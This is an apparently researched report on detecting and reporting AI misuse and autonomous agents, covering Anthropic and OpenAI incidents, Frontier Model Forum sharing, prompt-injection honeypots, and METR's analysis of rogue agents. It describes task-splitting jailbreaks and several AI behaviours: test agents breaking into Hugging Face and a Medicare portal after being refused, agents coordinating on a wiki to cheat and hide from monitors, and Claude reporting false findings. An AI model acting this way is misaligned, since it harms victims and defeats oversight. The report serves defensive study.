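Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a committee of the US Congress that in November 2025 Google described the first known malware that used a general-purpose AI model to write malicious functions while the malware was running. In February 2026, Google also reported on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities.

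In July 2026, Microsoft reported on an attack it called CaptiveCrunch. The Russian group with the self-repairing malware had broken into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and sent guests to servers that delivered malware. Microsoft described the theft and the delivery. Two months later, Anthropic added an account of how the same group had used AI to register domains, set up servers and run its phishing.

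Anthropic's reports have become more relevant to hosting companies over time. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) includes cases of large-scale extortion and of ransomware sold by someone with only basic coding skills. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse that its automated safeguards and investigators had found. The public reports cover only selected cases, and Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones for its September 2026 report, so the reports are a poor guide to typical misuse.

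### The GTG-1002 espionage report

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. Anthropic called the attackers GTG-1002 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group) and attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

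The attackers built their system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The system divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, which looked harmless individually. The attackers also told Claude they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes checking its findings and approving the attack.

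Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries.

The deception worked for a while, but Anthropic detected the sustained activity in mid-September 2025. At its peak, the group was making thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than a person could type. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It told the authorities, some of the affected organisations and unnamed industry partners. Anthropic doesn't mention any hosting company or say what happened to the attackers' servers.

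The account Anthropic published that November contains no domains, IP addresses or file hashes, and security researchers complained about the lack of such indicators. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* described the account as "90% Flex 10% Value". The security news site BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information about the attacks and got no answer.

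The critics were right that a hosting company could do nothing with Anthropic's report. File hashes wouldn't have helped much, because the group relied on free tools that legitimate security testers also use. Network addresses might have helped, because a host could have compared them with its customer records. The attackers ran commands on dedicated machines and needed some way for a target to signal that an exploit had worked, and Anthropic probably saw some of the addresses involved in Claude's commands.

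The report may have left out the addresses because they belonged to hacked third parties, or because Anthropic gave them to the authorities and partners privately. It doesn't give a reason, although it ends by calling for more threat sharing across the industry.

### Indicators in Anthropic's later cases

Ten months later, Anthropic published indicators for many of its cases. It hasn't said whether the criticism prompted this. The table shows what it reported about five of those cases.

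| Case | Published | Told or offered privately | Reported result beyond banned accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating apps with AI personas | Domains, an IP address, app names | Apple, Google, other AI developers | Other developers acted against the studio's use of their models |
| ShinyHunters data thieves | A domain, Telegram groups, IP addresses | Authorities, industry partners, victims | None |
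| About 70 fake news sites | A sample of the sites and an identifier they shared | Full list of sites and accounts | None |
| Covert access for virologists | A description without names | Affected AI developers, governments | Partners took down relay networks |
| Surveillance platform in Mali | A description | None mentioned | None, and the platform kept running |

The clearest leads for hosting companies came from Anthropic's disclosures about a Chinese studio's dating apps. The studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas, which chatted with at least 25,000 people during two weeks of April 2026. Anthropic published three of the studio's domains, the address and network number of a US proxy, and the name of a server on Google's cloud. With those details and exact times, a host could identify the customer within minutes.

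But Anthropic observed the proxy in April and didn't publish its address until September, when the host might already have given the address to somebody else. A public threat report is therefore a poor substitute for an abuse report sent while the server is still in use. Anthropic doesn't say whether it sent an abuse report or whether anybody switched the servers off.

One member of the ShinyHunters group used ten rented Amazon servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys. Anthropic says it worked with industry partners, which could include Amazon, but it doesn't say whether Amazon suspended the servers.

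The closest case to a hosting takedown came in May 2026. A reseller was giving access to Claude to virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, by sending their requests through machines in the United States. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with unnamed partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator regained access within days.

### Channels for sharing

The main formal channel belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement, whose scope it had spent a year defining with their experts and lawyers (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*).

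The Frontier Model Forum reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), safety procedures and information about security flaws. It gave no figures and no example of an attack that the exchange had stopped.

The agreement is mainly about protecting models. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, it covers weaknesses in models, attempts to access or manipulate models without permission, and models' dangerous abilities. The second category can include indicators. GTG-1002's deception of Claude seems to fit that category, but a server whose owner uses a paid account to guess other people's passwords fits less obviously.

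Hosting companies have no defined role in the Forum's information sharing. The Forum plans to try sharing with outsiders, starting with other AI developers. Three of its members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also rent out servers, so their abuse desks could benefit if colleagues pass the information on. No member has said publicly that this happens, and a small host outside the Forum would not receive the information.

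Suspending a server also requires faster contact than sharing lessons between developers does. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguishes incident reporting, which goes from companies to regulators after the event, from incident response, which happens in real time and involves the affected parties. A hosting company could help with the response.

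The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a separate information-sharing centre for AI, modelled on those that banks, energy companies and other industries use to exchange warnings. Meserole, who runs the Forum, told Congress in June 2026 that building on existing channels would be faster than setting up new institutions. The channels he listed were developers' direct agreements with the government, the Forum's own agreement and the established industry centres. He didn't mention an AI centre, which suggests that it had not yet become important in practice.

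No 2026 agreement seems to make hosting companies regular participants in any of these exchanges. A developer that wants a server removed can still write to the host's abuse address like anyone else, and large hosts would presumably take a detailed report from OpenAI or Anthropic seriously.

### Why developers hold information back

Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under competition and export control law. Competition law restricts what rivals can tell one another, because they could use exchanges of security information to coordinate their business. He also wanted developers to know when the public could demand to see information they had volunteered to the government.

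These concerns about a group of competing AI companies are reasonable, but they hardly explain why one of them would fail to report a single malicious server to the company that hosts it.

Privacy is a better reason for developers to be cautious about what they share. Anthropic found that two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Those customers thought they were using another company's model, and their requests included working login details for a Russian government database. A developer can't publish such logs, but a hosting company needs only an address, exact times and enough evidence to show what the server was doing, not the conversations themselves.

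Publication can also harm people who may have done nothing wrong. Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries in its biological cases because the people involved were working scientists and it didn't claim that they intended harm. Developers may worry, too, that others will learn from a detailed account how to avoid detection.

Developers have a commercial incentive to publicize attacks they foiled, which advertises their vigilance, and to keep quiet about attacks that succeeded, which may embarrass them. Anthropic does admit failures, including a Chinese surveillance operation in which Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. Still, the developer alone chooses which cases the public sees, and no outsider can check the selection.

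### Open-weight models on rented servers

This sharing depends on the criminal using a model that the developer runs. Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Somebody with a copy can run it on a rented server, leaving the developer with no account to ban and no requests to examine.

A developer can do little once an operator has moved to a local model. In the Malian case, a consultant used Claude to design a system for the state intelligence service. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards and writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the finished system ran on local models in Mali, so the ban only stopped further design work. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to build military targeting software had also connected the software to a self-hosted model.

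Stricter monitoring may push more people in this direction. The reseller that served virologists added a feature that sent requests to more permissive models if Claude would refuse them. Some criminals already use free agent programs such as PentAGI, which automate much of an attack. With an open-weight model, such a program could run entirely on rented machines.

Meserole warned that distillation makes this worse because it copies a model's abilities without its safeguards, and anyone can misuse the copy once its developer releases it openly. Anthropic reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy American models' hacking skills this way before releasing its GLM 5.3 model.

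Nobody knows how much misuse runs on open-weight models, because the developers' figures cover only the models they operate themselves. A company that offers an open-weight model as an online service could monitor its users much as Anthropic does. If a criminal installs the model on a rented server, the hosting company may be the only business that deals with the criminal, and it would have to look inside the server to find out what the model was doing.

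## How the AI agent intrusions of 2026 came to light

The agents behind the best-documented intrusions of 2026 ran on OpenAI's computers while the company was training and testing them, and OpenAI could in principle have read every command. That should have made them much easier to detect than open-weight models on rented servers, but OpenAI still took nine days to connect its agents with one break-in and up to 54 days to find another.

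In June, one of OpenAI's agents reached non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Agents that were probably also OpenAI's used a German wiki to exchange messages.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| First access | 11 July | 19 June | Not stated |
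| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Apparently the wiki's moderators |
| Sign | Several security alerts that fitted together | A review of old agent runs | Not stated |
| Time to detection | Under two and a half days | Up to 54 days | Not stated |
| Link to OpenAI | Found on 20 July | Known once OpenAI found the run | Public by 7 September |
| Who was told | Police and the public, then OpenAI | The agency that runs the portal | Not stated |
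| Part played by an abuse feed or blocklist | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Part played by a CSIRT | One repeated the news afterwards | The agency told the national cyber authority | Not stated |
| Part played by a hosting provider | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### Hugging Face finds an intruder but not its owner

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the discovery to software that uses a language model to sort security alerts, several of which together pointed to a break-in. The agents first extracted data from a production system early on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action came on the afternoon of Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access, so detection took less than two and a half days. That was quick, but still too slow for this kind of attacker, because the agents went from controlling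 one small part of the system to having administrator powers over several groups of machines in under 13 hours, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

Hugging Face later gave a less flattering account in a longer report on 27 July. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several security systems had produced warnings, but nobody connected them while the attack was running. Both accounts could be true if the software connected the warnings only near the end. The weekend may also have mattered, since Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

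Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was running the agents or which model they used. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they were using as a base. By 20 July, the company had also found the name of an OpenAI server and a storage service account where the agents kept files.

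The announcement of 16 July included none of these indicators, so OpenAI couldn't compare them with its own records. The announcement did describe a swarm of agents that seemed to run on security research software, and OpenAI had been running tests of that kind the same week. But OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected.

A separate incident revealed the connection. On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected unusual activity on the company's own systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' stored files, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and it also recognised the storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail because it is how OpenAI found out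 that it was responsible. OpenAI (2026) made the connection public on 21 July.

Indicators eventually identified the source only because the two companies happened to compare them privately. The comparison might have come much later if the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone on 19 July.

### Alerts that OpenAI had already received

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop its agents. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through an internal server that supplied software packages. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a test of hacking ability, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

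On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the package server and made it unavailable. Responders investigated the next day and found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it, and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes its software. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

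OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, 22 days after the alert of 27 June. The response to the last alert took about five and a half hours. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier alerts as signs that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on", and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

The monitoring tools had worked, and the responders had found the right test. They seem to have misjudged what they saw, perhaps because they expected hacking in a hacking test. OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know at the time that the agents were communicating with one another, or what this meant. A hosting company could make a similar mistake if a customer had told it that a server was for security research.

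Most of this account comes from OpenAI. It asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but only of events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period excludes the alerts of 27 June and 5 July and the two days in which OpenAI discovered its role. Outsiders have therefore examined what the agents did more closely than how OpenAI missed it.

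### Eighty-three days to an email about Medicare

The Medicare case is the clearest example of an intrusion that the victim didn't notice. During an internal test, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicines. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent first used the portal as researchers ordinarily do, and broke in after the portal refused it some information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had clearly been telling the agent "no". The refusals could have alerted Services Australia, which runs the portal, but there is no sign that anyone there acted on them.

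OpenAI found the intrusion only because the Hugging Face case had prompted it to review old agent runs. The dates below come from emails and other documents that the government released to parliament, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks in | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | 12 August at the latest | 54 |
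| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia reads the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Services Australia tells the national cyber authority and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 92 |

(Many reports date the break-in to 18 June, which it still was in the United States. Counting from then to the Australian date of the email gives 84 days.)

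OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It took up to 54 days to find the intrusion and at least another 29 to report it. OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This is a weak excuse, since an earlier report would have let the agency check its own logs while OpenAI investigated. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned to inform victims even when it has only partial information.

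OpenAI's choice of address caused further delay. It wrote to a mailbox where the public can report security flaws, which the agency's staff checked once a day. They opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and a weekend followed. Automated abuse reports often get stuck in the same way, but this one came from a world-famous technology company and concerned a government website. Phoning the national cyber authority, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), would probably have been quicker. The directorate contacted OpenAI the day after it learned of the case.

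Kwon agreed at the inquiry that without the email, the break-in "might not have been discovered", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He had some interest in saying so, because it makes OpenAI's disclosure look more valuable, but nothing in the released emails contradicts him. The agency hadn't found the intrusion in almost three months. Even with the email, its staff needed until 15 September to confirm the flaw, and they were still checking the logs three days later.

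Even later, investigators had trouble telling an agent's ordinary visits from its attempts to break in. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the agents' contact with three other government sites, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's, had been "entirely normal". But according to the timeline published in November, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute just before it turned to Medicare. The failed attempt may have looked like ordinary traffic to the site's owner.

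### A wiki that moderators had to clean up

Anyone may edit the German wiki, so the agents didn't need to break in. Researchers found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits, according to Fortune (2026). The agents used the pages to share advice on cheating, hacking and hiding their activity from the people monitoring them. The wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, and one agent responded by posting a workaround for the others on a backup page.

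The moderators evidently recognised the content as unwanted, but they may not have known who was writing it. The researchers' findings became public in early September, ten to 14 weeks after the deletions began. OpenAI is the likely source of the activity. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and although anyone could have chosen those names, the activity also stopped abruptly after visitors linked to the company came to the site.

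These agents were easy to trace because the names they used on thousands of edits more or less identified who ran them. A human spammer trying to avoid attention would be unlikely to do this, and agents with neutral names might have been mistaken for ordinary spammers.

### Other developers' agents

OpenAI's agents have got into other people's systems, and Anthropic's have also hacked other organisations' websites, as Information Age notes in its account of the Australian inquiry. Anthropic told the inquiry it had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. It also said it would tell the Australian authorities within days if it detected an agent taking unintended actions, which would be much faster than OpenAI's notification.

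bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian-language article about the Medicare case, briefly mentions that Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a security test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind.

### What feeds, CSIRTs and hosts contributed

Neither Hugging Face's announcement nor OpenAI's timeline credits an abuse feed or a blocklist with helping to discover the intrusions. This is unsurprising in the Hugging Face case because the agents passed most of their instructions through well-known public services, and noze argues that traffic to such services doesn't trigger alerts based on domain reputation. URLhaus's domain blocklists also leave out the most popular domains.

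The agents attacked Hugging Face from a customer's compromised application at Modal, a company that rents out computing power. They first ran their own commands there on the morning of 9 July and were still using it late on 12 July. This is the standard situation for an abuse report, because a customer's hacked server was attacking a third party. OpenAI's report doesn't mention anyone sending Modal such a report during those days, or Modal noticing the activity itself. Modal has said that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way", but a host's own systems can be secure while a customer's server attacks somebody else.

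The storage service that held the agents' files, which OpenAI doesn't name, was in a similar position. The agents had found a user's leaked password online and used that person's account from 9 to 13 July. The files were still publicly accessible about a week later, when OpenAI, whose agents had put them there, arranged for their removal. This was the closest thing to a takedown in the affair.

National response teams became involved late. ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) repeated Hugging Face's announcement five days after it appeared. In Australia, the developer warned the portal's owner, who told the national authority five days later, so information flowed in the opposite direction from usual.

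### Agents with a known owner

All these agents belonged, or probably belonged, to a company that could switch them off and search its own records. OpenAI's review covers tests going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). It uses about 50 petabytes of data and 7,000 specialised processors, and costs more than $500,000 a day. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

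If a criminal had run the same agent on a rented server, nobody would have done such a review, and the Medicare portal's operator would have received no email. Hugging Face would probably still have noticed its intruder, because its own alerts led to the discovery, but it might have had nobody to write to except Modal and the police.

Stopping the agents would also have been harder if they had belonged to a stranger. OpenAI began shutting down the tests within hours of the alert on 19 July. By 23 July it had shut down nearly everything running on that family of models, and two days later it ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It found one more version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. Hugging Face could only remove the agents from its own machines. To stop a stranger's agents, someone would have to find each server they run on and persuade its host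 to act.

In other respects, an agent run by a stranger might be easier to catch. OpenAI had switched off safeguards for its hacking tests, and it says its safeguards for paying customers would have flagged the activity at Hugging Face as unsafe. Nobody has tested this claim independently, and those safeguards wouldn't help with an open-weight model. The agent that drove most of the attack was also an unreleased research model, trained to be unusually persistent, so the agents available to most criminals in July 2026 may have been less capable.

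The known cases also don't show how many intrusions went unnoticed. They came to light because a victim was watching closely, a developer searched its records, or moderators objected to strange edits, so an intrusion that met none of these conditions would be missing from the list. Australia is considering a law that would make developers report such incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic both say they would welcome it. The law would speed up notifications like the one about Medicare, but a developer can report only what it finds. The total of 100 organisations would be more informative if OpenAI also disclosed how many of them had already noticed the intrusions.

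## Which signals autonomous software that is not malware would give

OpenAI could trace its agents because it could search its own records. If no known company ran the agents, outsiders would have to notice them by their effects on other people, and those effects depend largely on how the software covers its expenses. The three hypothetical programs below run on rented servers, each with an AI model choosing every step and nobody supervising it.

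The intrusion program breaks into other machines and uses them. The fraud program earns money from spam and fake shops. The quiet program translates documents for paying customers, rents its servers openly, pays its bills and does no visible harm.

| Sensor or reporter | Intrusion program | Fraud program | Quiet program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Record any attack on a decoy | Usually nothing | Nothing |
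| Spam traps | Nothing | Record mail sent to a trap | Nothing |
| Sandboxes | Useful if it leaves a file that somebody submits | Useful only if it spreads malware | Nothing to run |
| Internet-wide scans | Attack tools that analysts know and that answer | Little | A model server left open by mistake |
| Domain and certificate records | Little | Names that imitate a brand | An ordinary name, if any |
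| Sinkholes | Nothing, unless it contacts a captured domain | The same | The same |
| Blocklist operators | Can list its address | Can list its addresses and domains | No grounds for a listing |
| Takedown firms and the public | Victims who notice | Banks, brands, shoppers | Nobody with a complaint |
| AI developer, if it uses a commercial model | Commands and their results | Scripts and messages | Requests for translations |
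| Hosting company | Complaints, outgoing attacks | Complaints, disputed payments | Sign-up details, payments, amount of traffic |

A spam trap records a message whether a person or a model wrote it, and Spamhaus can list an attacking address without knowing what software runs there. The existing system should catch the intrusion and fraud programs about as well as it catches people doing the same things, though it may never show that a model was involved.

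For the quiet program, only the last two rows contain anything regular, and neither is suspicious. The hosting company might see steady traffic to an AI developer or a heavily used graphics processor, but it would see the same from thousands of small software firms.

### Decoys that test for AI

The longest-running attempt to count AI attackers comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies the dangers of capable AI. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) modified Cowrie, a free honeypot that imitates a server's remote login. They used a technique called prompt injection, hiding messages to language models in the login banner, files and the output of common commands. One message was a request to run an invented command, "cat8193". An ordinary attack script can't follow such a request, so the system counted any visitor that did as a potential AI agent.

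A curious person might obey too, so the system also measured response times. Palisade's own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, which is faster than most people can read and type. One visitor that obeyed took more than 10 seconds between commands and was probably human. Timing can rule out people but not scripts, because most ordinary bots respond as fast as the agents.

In about three months, decoys on 10 IP addresses recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post about the same project, gives an earlier count of seven potential agents that passed only the first of two tests and one confirmed agent that passed both. By early 2026, the decoys had recorded over 21 million attempts, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones, according to a report on ways to detect AI attackers by Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) for the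 Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

The rate of potential agents fell from about one in a million attempts to one in 1.5 million, while agents became far more capable. The fall probably reflects a less effective test rather than a real decline in agents, because developers now train models to resist prompt injection. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) calls the technique unreliable against leading models and adds that it alerts the agent to the trap.

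Remote login may also be a poor place to look. Researchers at the Czech Technical University ran 11 login decoys for 15 days and recorded 177,622 sessions in which an attacker got in, according to Help Net Security's *Non-interactive SSH attacks dominate after login* (2026). In 99.23% of them, the attacker ran one command and left, usually within a second, which leaves a researcher very little behaviour to judge. Only 0.10%, or about 180 sessions, were interactive.

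Newer decoys that imitate AI services have produced more detailed cases. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec ran a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI model. Attackers who wanted free computing power sent it their agent's complete instructions, as Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports. The instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval and came with about 74 tools, including some for scanning, copying databases and controlling a botnet. The agent was also meant to install cryptocurrency-mining software.

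Victims and hosting companies rarely get to read an attacker's instructions, so this is unusually good evidence of intent, but it is much weaker evidence of scale. The decoy logged over 127,000 requests, but most were searches for AI services and attempts to use stolen keys. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec doesn't say how many attackers there were or whether the agent compromised anyone.

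Amazon's cloud division, AWS, described another case in December 2026. AWS has tens of thousands of decoys in a network called MadPot, one of which imitated a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to tools. A visitor read the list of tools, which had no public documentation, and 348 milliseconds later correctly used the one that gave out fake cloud passwords. It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error and tried five ways of copying data, according to Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026).

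AWS concluded with moderate confidence that this was an autonomous agent, because a person would have needed hours to understand the tools and a fixed script couldn't have used unfamiliar ones. The longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, support this because they came when the visitor changed its approach. The first step is less convincing evidence. It took a third of a second, which is very quick for a language model, and a script that searched the list for words such as "credentials" could have done it. The attack may have combined a script with a language model.

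Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that AWS also counted 6.2 million attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 680,000 in the first. Most of the attackers may have been ordinary scripts.

In a smaller field test, the security company NebuSec put decoys for AI attack tools on its website on 15 November 2026. By the end of the month it had verified five sessions, two from the tool ARTEX and three from one it couldn't name, according to @IT's *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた*. Some of these visitors could have been security researchers trying out the tools.

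### Recognising the model behind an attack

Pasquini and colleagues wanted to identify which model was attacking. Their decoys offer bait, such as fake access keys, but first require the visitor to name its model and write a short record of the change it wants to make. In about a third of the test runs, the visitor gave at least one false name, often that of a retired model. After discarding such names, the researchers correctly identified the model from its own statements in 89% of runs.

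When an agent gave no usable name, the researchers compared its writing with samples from known models. The combined method identified the correct model out of 15 about 90% of the time. Other tests measured how the harness, the software surrounding the model, handled events such as slow replies. These tests identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs. Agents told to hide their identity still wrote in a recognisable style.

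This could help defenders link attacks on different networks to the same kind of agent. But the method assumes that the visitor is an agent, so the accuracy figures don't measure how often it would mistake an ordinary script or a person for one. It also works only if the agent tries to get what the decoy offers, and the quiet program has no reason to request somebody else's access keys.

Malware that queries a language model is easier to fit into the existing system. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe two examples from 2025. LAMEHUG, which Russian state hackers used against Ukraine, requested its commands from a model while it was running. PROMPTFLUX sent Google's Gemini an hourly request to rewrite the malware's entire source code. Both involve a malicious file, so a sandbox can run it and record its request to the model. MalwareBazaar can accept a sample, and the AI developer can cancel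 the account. The request alone would prove little, because much legitimate software contacts the same services.

### Scans for exposed models

Several groups have scanned the internet for Ollama, a free program for running AI models on one's own machine, with very different results. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* reports just over 1,100 open servers, about 20% of which offered models anyone could use. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeated Cisco's search in April 2026 and found more than 25,000, partly because the search engine had got better at recognising Ollama. The security company SentinelOne and the scanning company Censys together counted 175,000, according to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*.

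Some of these servers are decoys, or honeypots, and a feed would include many of them if its publisher didn't filter them out. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reports that over 70% of the apparent Ollama machines on one Amazon network offered at least 49 different services, which is implausible for a real server. Excluding machines with more than 45 services left about 10,600 Ollama services.

A scan shows that a model server accepts requests from anyone, but not what people use it for. Of the 175,000 machines counted, 48% could call tools, which let a model run code or fetch data. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* places 32% of the machines at the largest cloud providers and 32% on telephone and home networks. SecurityWeek reports that SentinelOne called this group of machines "only partially attributable", so even finding the owners is difficult.

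Hosting companies can best use these results the way they use Shadowserver's reports on vulnerable machines, by telling customers to close the server to outsiders. That would deprive programs like the one Symantec caught of free computing power. Others are already looking for such computing power. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) published two weeks of logs from a server that ran no AI software, and they show somebody systematically searching for MCP servers and exposed models.

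Shadowserver's daily scans for AI attack frameworks are closer to a search for hostile agents, but like any scan, they miss unfamiliar software and programs that don't respond to probes.

### A thousand false alarms for nine servers

Suppose any hosting company could test the servers on its own network for the kind of program that investigators are looking for. Among 1,000,000 servers, 10 run such a program. The test catches nine of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other servers.

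- Correct alarms: 0.9 × 10 = 9
- False alarms: 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alarms that are correct: 9 / 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct, because harmless servers far outnumber the targets. If an analyst needs half an hour to check each alarm, finding the nine servers takes more than 500 hours. For half of the alarms to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about one harmless server in 111,000.

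A second test would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first test's. With the same accuracy, it would keep about eight of the nine targets and only one of the 1,000 false alarms. But both tests would probably look for signs of AI, so both would flag legitimate AI agents. If 10,000 of the million servers run agents for ordinary businesses, even a perfect AI detector would flag all 10,000 along with the 10 targets. Investigators would then have to work out which agents nobody controls, which Mittelsteadt and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

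Security teams already get more alerts than they can check. One study that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite found an average of 4,484 a day, with 67% never reviewed. In another, analysts with AI assistance finished their investigations 45% to 61% faster. That would cut the 500 hours considerably, but an assistant can't settle a case if the evidence on the server fits an honest customer equally well.

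Decoys largely avoid the problem because nobody has a legitimate reason to use them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect almost no false alarms from them. That expectation is reasonable for a decoy inside a company's network, but on the open internet even Shadowserver's harmless scanners visit decoys.

### What a report could accuse it of

Suppose investigators are certain that a particular server runs the quiet program, and they write to its hosting company. The company finds no malware, spam, attacks or unpaid bills. The case doesn't fit M3AAWG's chart of priorities or the entry rules of abuse.ch and Spamhaus. Running an AI agent on a rented server is normal for a customer.

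A host with terms as broad as GoDaddy's could still suspend the account, but it would have little reason to. Customers would be right to worry about a host that cut them off because a stranger suspected their software was running autonomously.

Rules about who the customer is look more useful than rules about what the software does. If the account is in a false name, the host may be able to close it whatever the server is doing. If the program runs on a stolen copy of a commercial model, the model's developer has obvious grounds for complaint. But evidence of either would have to come from outside the abuse feeds.

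Reporting the intrusion program is much simpler, and the reporter needn't mention AI. The host only needs logs that show the attacks and their exact times. Adding an unproven theory about an autonomous agent might make the report less credible.

### Whether growth forces a program into the open

A program that spreads quietly, without committing crimes, may be unrealistic. It would need money for more servers every month, and crime can pay quickly without requiring references. METR, the research organisation that later examined the Hugging Face attack, analysed in 2024 how AI agents might copy themselves and grow without human control. It expected that they could earn significant revenue from existing kinds of scam and obtain processors through illegitimate channels, according to the AI-written summary in PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*.

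Symantec's case fits this expectation. The agent had tools for finding more leaked keys and open models, which Symantec took as a sign that it was "meant to sustain itself, with each compromise capable of funding the next". Such a program has to keep scanning and breaking into systems, and a honeypot or a victim could detect any attempt. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing decoys around the things a self-sustaining agent would need, such as processors, cloud passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

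METR concluded that the authorities probably couldn't shut down hidden groups of such agents. The British government's experience with fake shops makes this believable, since the median shop stayed online for 20 days in 2021. Visible abuse gives investigators a place to start, but removing a shop doesn't remove the server where the model runs.

METR also gave lower priority to a specific test threshold for this threat and concentrated on measuring agents' general abilities. This choice about what to test doesn't mean that METR considered the threat impossible. The analysis is two years old, and agents have improved a great deal since.

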